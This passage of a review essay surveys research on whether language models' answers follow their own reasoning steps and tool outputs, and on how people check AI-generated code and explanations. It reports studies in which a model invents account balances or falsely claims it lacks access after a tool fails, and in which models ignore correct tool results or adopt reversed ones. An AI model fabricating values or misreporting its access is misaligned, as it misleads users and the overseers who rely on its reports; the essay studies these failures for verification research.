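F_ID = (1/N) Σ 1[C(mᵢ) = yᵢ]

F_Strong = (1/N) Σ 1[C(mᵢ) = yᵢ and C(m′ᵢ) = y′ᵢ]

N is the number of cases. For case i, mᵢ and yᵢ are the model's recorded steps and answer, and m′ᵢ and y′ᵢ are the steps and answer after the edit. C is the rule that turns steps into an answer, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. F_ID measures how often the model's answer agrees with its own steps. F_Strong also requires the answer to agree with the edited steps.

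Two of the paper's chemistry examples show how the scoring works. The grade should equal the number of checklist items marked true. For one student, Qwen3-8B marks seven items true and gives a grade of 7. When the team flips one item, the model changes the grade to 6, so this case counts toward both scores. For another student, the model gives a grade of 6. The paper describes the model's checklist as supporting this grade, but only four items are marked true, so under the stated rule the case should count toward neither score. After the team substitutes the correct checklist, which has two true items, the model gives the right grade of 2. A hypothetical third student has a checklist total and grade of 5, and the grade stays at 5 when the team flips an item to make the total 4. Over these three cases, F_ID is 2/3, F_Strong is 1/3, and the gap is 33 points.

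The paper's text puts the average gap at about 18 to 23 points on three of the benchmarks. Averaging all 12 models in its results gives slightly larger figures for two of them:

| Benchmark | F_ID (%) | F_Strong (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 63 | 46 | 18 |
| AVeriTeC | 70 | 46 | 24 |
| TabFact | 29 | 22 | 7 |
| CRUXEval | 46 | 23 | 24 |

The gap on TabFact is small because the models' answers agreed with their own queries only 29% of the time, which left few cases in which an edit could break the agreement. The edit broke it in about a quarter of those cases, almost the same proportion as on RiceChem, and in about half on CRUXEval. The small gap is therefore not a sign of greater reliance on the queries.

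Bigger models did better on RiceChem, where the grade depends on adding up the checklist, but often did worse on CRUXEval. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, scored 74% before the edits and 16% when its answers also had to match the edited trace. A model this capable can work out the output from the function itself, which remains in the prompt.

One objection is that an edited trace is often false. Someone who saw "y = 7" beside a function that adds 1 to 3 might reasonably assume the 7 was a mistake and answer 8. A model that ignored the edit for the same reason would be showing good judgement, and its original answer might still have come from the original trace. Somov and colleagues tested part of this explanation by warning two models that someone might have altered the steps, and telling them to give the steps priority over the question if the two conflicted. With a still stronger version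 that called the steps "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH", Qwen3-8B's F_Strong rose from 52% to 63% on RiceChem but fell from 31% to 21% on AVeriTeC. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell on RiceChem and rose on AVeriTeC.

The models were generally more likely to follow an edit that introduced an error than one that corrected an error. This is the opposite of what we would expect if they resisted edits because the edits were false. But the models received corrections only where they had first got the steps wrong, and those cases were probably harder.

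Training had a more consistent effect than instructions. Somov and colleagues trained the same two models on pairs of responses to prefer the response that followed the edited steps. F_Strong rose for both models on both RiceChem and CRUXEval. The largest gain was Qwen3-8B's on RiceChem, from 52% to 73%. But on AVeriTeC, the same model's accuracy at judging claims rose from 63% to 92% while its F_Strong fell from 31% to 29%, so it had not become more responsive to edits.

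### Giving the last step to a tool

Somov and colleagues then had eight of the models pass their steps to a tool that applied the rule. For the chemistry task, the model filled in the checklist and copied it into a tool call as a list of true and false values. The tool counted the true values, and its output became the grade.

In most cases, the gap between the two scores fell below 3 points. The main exceptions were on RiceChem, where Gemma-2 2B had a gap of 26 points and Falcon-3 3B had one of 18. Both are small models that often failed to write a correct call. The smallest Llama model also failed on CRUXEval. The size of the improvement on AVeriTeC is uncertain because the paper's starting figures are inconsistent. It reports a gap of 63 points for Qwen3-8B in this comparison and 41 in the main results. The remaining gaps on AVeriTeC were all 3 points or less.

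The improvement has at least two causes. Some models had trouble adding up a checklist, which the tool does perfectly. On CRUXEval, the stronger models had apparently been working out the answer from the function, which they could no longer do once the answer had to come from the tool. In both cases, the model only had to copy its steps into the call, which is much easier than reasoning from them.

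Copying does not correct the steps. The tool would have given the second chemistry student a grade of 4 because the model marked four items true. That grade matches the checklist but is twice the correct grade.

### Correct results that the model ignores

In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied maths models that write Python, read the output and then write an answer. In one problem, the model had to find the square of the smallest distance from the origin to the curve y = ½x² − 9. The code returned the correct value, 17, but the model answered 18, which it had reached in its own reasoning.

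Xu and colleagues used a language model to check more than 32,000 cases for conflicts between the tested model's reasoning and the tool's output. Between 40% and 60% of the wrong answers involved such a conflict, and in over half of these conflicts the model kept to its own reasoning. Cases where the model ignored a correct tool output made up at least 15% of the errors for each of four models on each of four datasets.

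A rule to accept every output would not solve the problem, because the code may be wrong. Xu and colleagues instead estimate how far to rely on each piece of code from the probabilities the model gave to its tokens:

confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here pᵢ is the highest probability that the model gave to any token at position i. A single low-probability token lowers this average more than it would lower an ordinary average. For probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the result is 0.68, while the ordinary average is 0.75. If the confidence is above a threshold, the software inserts an instruction to accept the output and answer from it. Otherwise it inserts an instruction to reconsider.

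The method raised average accuracy on five sets of maths problems by 4.1 to 7.5 points for eight open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The gains suggest that the models had been discarding useful results, although some may come from the extra prompt to reconsider. The method is weak when a model confidently misreads a question. Such a model would probably assign high probability to the line that subtracts the returned loaves, and the software would then prompt it to accept 62.

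A checker can find an ignored result by comparing the last output with the answer. This is easy when the output is 17 and the answer is 18, but it takes more work when an agent has run a dozen programs and the answer uses the outputs of several.

### Values that no tool returned

A tool can also fail to supply the information the model needs. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions about fictional company records, such as a bank account's balance. The model had to call a tool, which always returned something unusable. If the balance came back as "#Zx!!", an honest reply would be that the account service had returned an unreadable value. A reply counted as dishonest if the model invented a balance, such as $4,182.30, or repeated "#Zx!!" as if it were the balance. It also counted as dishonest if the model refused on false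 grounds, for example by claiming that it had no access to account balances.

When the prompt told the model to base its answer on the tool's value, 14.1% of 688 replies were dishonest, compared with 10.2% without that instruction. The kind of tool failure mattered much more. Under the first prompt, none of the replies were dishonest when the tool reported an error, but 45.3% were when it reported success and replaced the value with "[REDACTED]".

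The best remedy was a short instruction to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before the answer, which cut dishonest replies from 14.1% to 0.9%. When the model was told to verify the output but given no way to report failure, 6.5% of replies were still dishonest. Software can also read the status line, and replies marked FAILED were honest more than 99% of the time.

The tools were simulated, so these percentages do not show how often agents invent values in practice. The main results also come from one model, and a larger model from the same family judged the replies. Only 30 replies were checked by hand. Three other models showed the same pattern in a smaller set of tests.

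An invented balance contradicts the record, but only someone who reads the tool's output will notice. Returning that output directly would stop the model from inventing a balance, but the user would then receive "#Zx!!". A ToolGate contract that required a number would reject that string but might accept an out-of-date balance.

### One inference from the output

A model may accept a tool's correct output and still fail to draw the right conclusion from it. Rajesh, Sethuraman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Derivation Depth Exposes Reasoning Failures in Tool-Augmented Music Analysis*, using five models that take both audio and text as input. In one task, the model had to say whether a piece of music changed to a major or a minor key. The researchers varied how much the tool's report left for the model to work out. They paired questions with opposite answers and gave credit only when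 both were right, so random guessing would score 25%.

When the report stated that the new key was major, all five models scored 100%. When it named the key as D major, the three open models scored between 57% and 81%, although they always identified a named key as major or minor when asked only that. The open models scored between 0% and 26% when the report gave a chord from which they had to infer the key, and 0% when it gave only the chord's notes. Gemini 2.5 Flash also dropped to 15% when given the chord. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which reasons before it answers, still scored 86% from the chord and 82% from its notes.

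The team also split the task into two calls. In the first, one of the open models wrote down what the report implied, and in the second, it answered using only that statement. On a different task, about how musical phrases end, this raised the score from 17% to 42% when the model had two inferences to make. On a task about the structure of a piece, it lowered the score from 90% to 38% because the statement left out a figure that the second call needed.

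A tool that states the conclusion avoids the failed inference, but the model then depends completely on the tool being right. When Rajesh and colleagues reversed the stated conclusion, all five models followed it in every pair, even with the audio available. Xu and colleagues' maths models, by contrast, often rejected correct results. One likely reason is that the maths models had already worked out an answer, while the music models could get little from the audio. On the key-change task, none of the music models scored above 17% from the recording alone. This can't be the whole explanation, because with real guitar recordings the open models could name the key from the audio 50% to 62% of the time, and they still adopted a wrong key from the tool in 33% to 100% of cases.

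## How well people check programs and text

A person usually has to decide whether the recorded steps represent the question. Yao and colleagues made such judgements when they labelled ReAct's output, as did the people who rated WebGPT's quotations, but neither group compared programs with text. Other experiments come closer to doing so.

### Explanations that let people verify an answer

Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) reviewed experiments in which an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. They argue that an explanation can make the person and the system together more accurate than either would be alone, but only when it lets the person verify the answer.

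The main example is a maze in which the system predicts whether a path leads to the exit. Without an explanation, the person must either solve the maze or trust the system. If the system draws the path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than searching the whole maze. Even a poor system can then be useful. Suppose Avery solves 80% of problems alone and the system solves only 10%, but Avery can always tell when the system is right. By accepting those answers and attempting the rest alone, Avery gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% right.

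Many explanations don't let a person check the system's answer. A system that classifies film reviews might label a review positive and highlight its praise for the special effects, but the person still has to read the rest to learn that the reviewer thought the film was terrible.

Fok and Weld list 29 experimental comparisons. In all five comparisons where they judge that the explanation let people verify the system's answer, the person and the system did better together than either did alone. The same was true in three of the other 24, but in those three it was true even when people saw only the system's answer and its confidence. The difference between the two groups is large, but five comparisons is a small number, and Fok and Weld classified the experiments themselves after the results were known.

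They also argue that, for a single decision, whether an explanation is faithful matters less than whether someone can use it to verify the answer. For example, if a proposed path through a maze reaches the exit, it doesn't matter how the system found it.

When a computer runs the program, the checker doesn't have to do the calculations, but how much work this saves depends on the problem. Reading the program about Olivia's bagels takes about as long as solving the problem, while reading a ten-line program that tries thousands of cases is far quicker than trying them by hand.

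Some explanations can confirm only one kind of answer. For example, a drawn path that crosses a wall doesn't show that a maze has no solution. Gemini's search for sets of six consecutive integers had a similar limit.

### The same solutions in four formats

The most direct comparison comes from Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. (This is not the group that studied GPT-4's code-based self-verification.) They recruited 129 students from two American universities and excluded four who had answered suspiciously fast or slowly. They randomly assigned each student to one of four formats:

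- **Plain text** was an ordinary chain of thought.
- **Interactive text** put the problem and a summary of its numbers beside the solution, showed one step at a time, and gave each quantity its own colour.
- **The program view** had a similar layout, but the steps were lines of pseudo-code, with playback buttons and a panel showing the value of each variable.
- **The graph** showed quantities as boxes and operations as the lines connecting them.

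Each student judged ten solutions of four to seven steps to GSM8K problems. One solution was correct, and each of the others contained a different kind of planted error: a miscalculation, a miscount, a wrong value from the question, a contradictory step, a missing step, an invented fact, a bad unit conversion, a wrong operator or a wrong formula. Students who said a solution was incorrect also had to say which step was wrong.

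| Format | Correct verdicts (%) | Wrong step located (%) | Average seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5 | 66.1 | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6 | 79.3 | 59.5 |
| Program view | 82.5 | 80.1 | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6 | 85.2 | 57.9 |

People were significantly more accurate with each of the three interactive formats than with plain text, both in their verdicts and in locating the wrong step. For verdicts, the p-values after correction for multiple comparisons were 0.047 for interactive text, 0.023 for the program view and 0.003 for the graph. For locating the wrong step, they were 0.045, 0.021 and less than 0.001. The three interactive formats did not differ significantly from one another in verdict accuracy, and no two formats differed significantly in time.

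The paper also reports an overall test across the four formats for each measure, but it gives the same result, H(3) = 13.12 and p = 0.004, for verdicts, step location and time. Three different datasets would almost never give identical results, so at least two of these are probably copying errors.

The formats did not differ significantly on any of the nine error types taken separately. Zhou and colleagues infer that the benefits extend across error types. But each student saw only one example of each type, so there are only about 31 judgements per format for each type. That is too few to show whether, say, the program view helps with wrong operators but not with missing steps.

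The verdict scores are hard to interpret because nine of the ten solutions were wrong. A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than the average for any format, so a format could raise scores just by making students more suspicious. The step-location scores are better evidence, since a student who guessed would rarely pick the right step. On this measure, students scored 13 to 19 points higher with the interactive formats than with plain text.

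### Pseudo-code against interactive text

Students' verdicts were correct more often with the program view than with plain text, by 9 points, but the layout, colours and summary also differed, so this result does not establish that code is easier to check. Interactive text is a fairer comparison because it shares most of those features with the program view. Compared with interactive text, the program view led by 1.9 points for verdicts, or about one extra correct verdict for every five students, and by 0.8 points for locating the error. These two formats still differed in more than notation, because only interactive text showed its steps one at a time.

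The program view also lacked the main advantage of an executed program, because the planted errors in its pseudo-code included miscalculations that an interpreter would not have made. One of the study's problems asks for the area in square feet of a bathroom floor that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. Pseudo-code could state that 10 × 6 = 50, but Python would return 60. However, if a program converted inches to feet by dividing by 10 instead of 12, Python would return 72 square feet instead of the correct 50 without raising an error. Execution would have removed the miscalculations and left most of the other kinds of error for the students to find.

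The study did not include students who saw only the problem and the answer, a comparison that follows from Fok and Weld's argument. GSM8K problems are meant for schoolchildren, and the students spent about a minute on each, so some may have solved the problem themselves and compared answers. The results are good evidence that a clear layout helps educated readers find mistakes in short solutions, but little evidence that pseudo-code helps more than equally well-presented text.

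### Analysts checking code and data

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) watched 22 professional analysts check work by OpenAI's Code Interpreter. Thirteen of the analysts described themselves as somewhat comfortable with programming at best. They could read Code Interpreter's explanation, code and comments, and open tables of the original, intermediate and final data. The study used ten analyses, eight of which contained an error that Code Interpreter had actually made. The analysts completed 52 checks, 39 of them on faulty analyses.

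Participants began 41 of the 52 checks with the procedure, asking what the system had done. They noticed a possible but unconfirmed problem 31 times, and in 17 of those cases they turned next to the data, asking whether the values made sense. They also used the tables to follow the procedure, for example by repeating a filter and comparing the number of rows.

Analysts found different errors in different ways. Two realized from the explanation that Code Interpreter had applied its steps in the wrong order. Another saw from the data that "Nivea Men" was a separate brand, so a list of the top Nivea products had left it out. One noticed *Jurassic World* on a list of Bollywood films. An analyst who was not very comfortable with Python learned from the code comments that Code Interpreter had calculated percentages the wrong way round.

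Gu and colleagues describe two cases in which an analyst accepted a faulty result. In one, the question was how many of the items bought in November had been returned. The right answer was the number of distinct products, but Code Interpreter added up the units. The analyst went through the original data by hand, but used the system's explanation and code to work out what result to expect. The faulty result matched that expectation, so the analyst accepted it.

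The other question was about flights arriving in a city. Code Interpreter filtered the data in the wrong order and counted booking records instead of distinct flights. The analyst was sceptical at first but became confident after comparing the explanation and code with the data.

In the first case, and probably the second, the analyst had adopted the system's interpretation of the question, so the data could only confirm that the code had implemented that interpretation. A model makes the same mistake if it checks the answer of 62 loaves by substituting it into its own faulty equation. It would have been safer to decide what "items" meant before reading the explanation.

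The study gives no overall rate of missed errors. In 11 of the 39 checks of faulty analyses, the record does not show the analyst noticing a problem before reaching a verdict or running out of time. Some of these analysts may still have reached the right verdict, so 11 is not a count of missed errors. The study also encouraged analysts to be vigilant, since the practice task contained an error and the researchers warned that other tasks might too.

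Analysts often found errors faster when Code Interpreter had stated its assumptions. In a task about hotel rankings, for example, it wrote that it assumed the "2021" column contained each hotel's rank that year, and several analysts realised that this was wrong. Stated assumptions make the translation easier to check, whereas the code alone may not help someone who doesn't know the data.

### Programmers and model critics

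Experienced programmers can miss bugs when they review code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI had contractors insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the code. They could run it and took about 50 minutes per item. ChatGPT caught substantially more of the bugs than the reviewers did, and so did CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that the team had trained to review answers.

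One of the paper's examples is a function that should open files only inside a directory called `/safedir`. ChatGPT's code checks whether the file's path starts with those characters, but paths inside a different directory called `/safedir2` also start with them. The function runs normally and would pass a simple test. CriticGPT pointed out the flaw and suggested a safer check.

McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, but also because they did not know some of the Python libraries and some bugs were very hard to find. They acknowledge some people could surely beat the models. CriticGPT was trained mostly on inserted bugs, which differ from the mistakes models make naturally. Contractors preferred its reviews to human ones 63% of the time on natural mistakes.

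The models also reported many more nonexistent bugs and trivial problems than people did. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's reviews produced more complete reviews than people working alone, with fewer false reports than CriticGPT made by itself.

The team also had CriticGPT review answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When it reported a problem, contractors who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer was substantially worse than its rating. Without a critique, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Part of this difference may be because CriticGPT picked out the more suspicious answers. Still, reviewers miss serious problems in text as well as in code.

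Model reviewers have improved since 2024, but false reports are still a problem. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, concludes that AI systems are better at finding bugs than fixing them, and worst at telling which of the bugs they report are real. Running the code can help a person tell whether a reported bug is real. If the report about `/safedir` includes a path that should be rejected, the person can run the function on that path and see whether it opens the file. They have no equally simple way to test a claim that a paragraph of reasoning is misleading.

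Reviewers do not always study the code itself. In *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025), several scientists said they read generated code line by line, but others looked for familiar patterns, such as a loop, or asked the model to explain what it had written. The usage logs included several cases where a scientist appeared to have missed an error. One scientist noticed nothing unusual about some code until the interviewer asked about it. Someone who relies on the model's explanation is again checking free text, and the explanation may not match the code.

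Unfamiliar notation can also make code hard to check. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025), 13 of 32 beginners mentioned library functions they did not understand. One had never seen an expression like `word[::-1]`, which reverses a word in Python. The phrase "reverse the word" would have been clear, but it would not have shown that the program did so.

### Business users who see only an explanation

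People who cannot program often depend entirely on written descriptions of what the code does. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) gave ten marketing and sales professionals eight data analyses about a fictional television company. A Llama model had written and run the code, but the participants saw only a description of the methods and results. The researchers corrected these descriptions where they did not match the code, which nobody does in ordinary use. They warned participants about mistakes in every task, asked them to restate the method, and offered a bonus to the three who did best.

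None of the flaws was caught consistently, and everyone missed some that could have led to bad business decisions. Many could be spotted without technical knowledge. In one task, the system had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000, which five of the ten participants noticed. Most participants didn't notice that the system had ignored holidays when explaining sudden peaks in sales, even though seasonal demand is a basic idea in marketing. They were generally better at spotting a wrong step than a missing one.

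Virk and Liu broke the descriptions into clearly separated steps and tested them on 18 new participants. Eight of nine now noticed that the system had tested only one price, but only four of nine did when the description also listed alternatives to each step. On half of the tasks, however, participants found the most flaws when they saw the alternatives. The groups were too small to say which format was better. Separating the steps substantially improved detection of only one flaw, the failure to test more than one price.

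*Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (2026) suggests that better tools can help people check code. With GPT-5.4 writing the code, its method produced correct programs more often than earlier methods that asked users clarifying questions or showed them candidate tests. The main study had only eight participants, a mix of programmers and non-programmers. Some failures occurred because the model did not properly apply a user's correct feedback.

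### Choosing the right output instead of reading the code

A person who can't read a program may still recognise the right result on a small example. *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to check SQL database queries. The paper's system, APEL, has Codex write several candidate queries, finds a tiny database on which they give different results, and asks a person which result is right.

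In one example, a query should return the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A faulty query makes one list of cat owners' first names and another of dog owners' first names, then returns the names on both lists. Even an expert might miss the error. But if Alice Jones has only a dog and Alice Smith has only a cat, the faulty query returns "Alice", which a non-programmer can see is wrong.

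Because people can make mistakes, APEL does not immediately discard a query when someone rejects its result. Instead, it updates the probability of each query:

p(s | r) ∝ p(s) · p(r | s(i))

Here s is a candidate query, i is the small database, s(i) is the query's result and r is the person's response. Suppose the faulty query starts with a probability of 0.6 and the correct one with 0.4, and people choose the right result 90% of the time. After one person rejects "Alice", the correct query's probability is (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1), or about 0.86. APEL asks each person up to three questions about a query, choosing the databases that should most reduce the uncertainty about which candidate is correct.

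Eleven non-programmers used APEL on 240 questions. Their combined responses selected a correct query 75% of the time, the same rate as the database experts who originally labelled the questions, compared with 59% for Codex's first choice. Zhong and colleagues measured all three figures against a new answer key that two of them had made with APEL, which may have favoured the method. But the original dataset's corresponding author endorsed their corrections.

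The databases have to be small enough for a person to check. In a simulation with a user who always chose correctly, APEL needed an average of 10 records per question and reached 91% accuracy. With the dataset's own sample databases, which averaged more than 33,000 records, accuracy was 86%.

The same approach could help with the bakery problem. A checker who doesn't read Python could work out how many loaves are left if the bakery bakes 10, sells 5 and gets 1 back, then compare that answer with the program's output. The correct program returns 6 and the faulty one returns 4. This works because the program applies the same steps to new numbers. If a model answers the new question in free text, it writes a new trace, which may correct the original mistake or contain a different one.

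APEL can only choose among the programs the model has written, so it fails if all of them are wrong. Like a hand-written test, it also depends on someone who understands the question.
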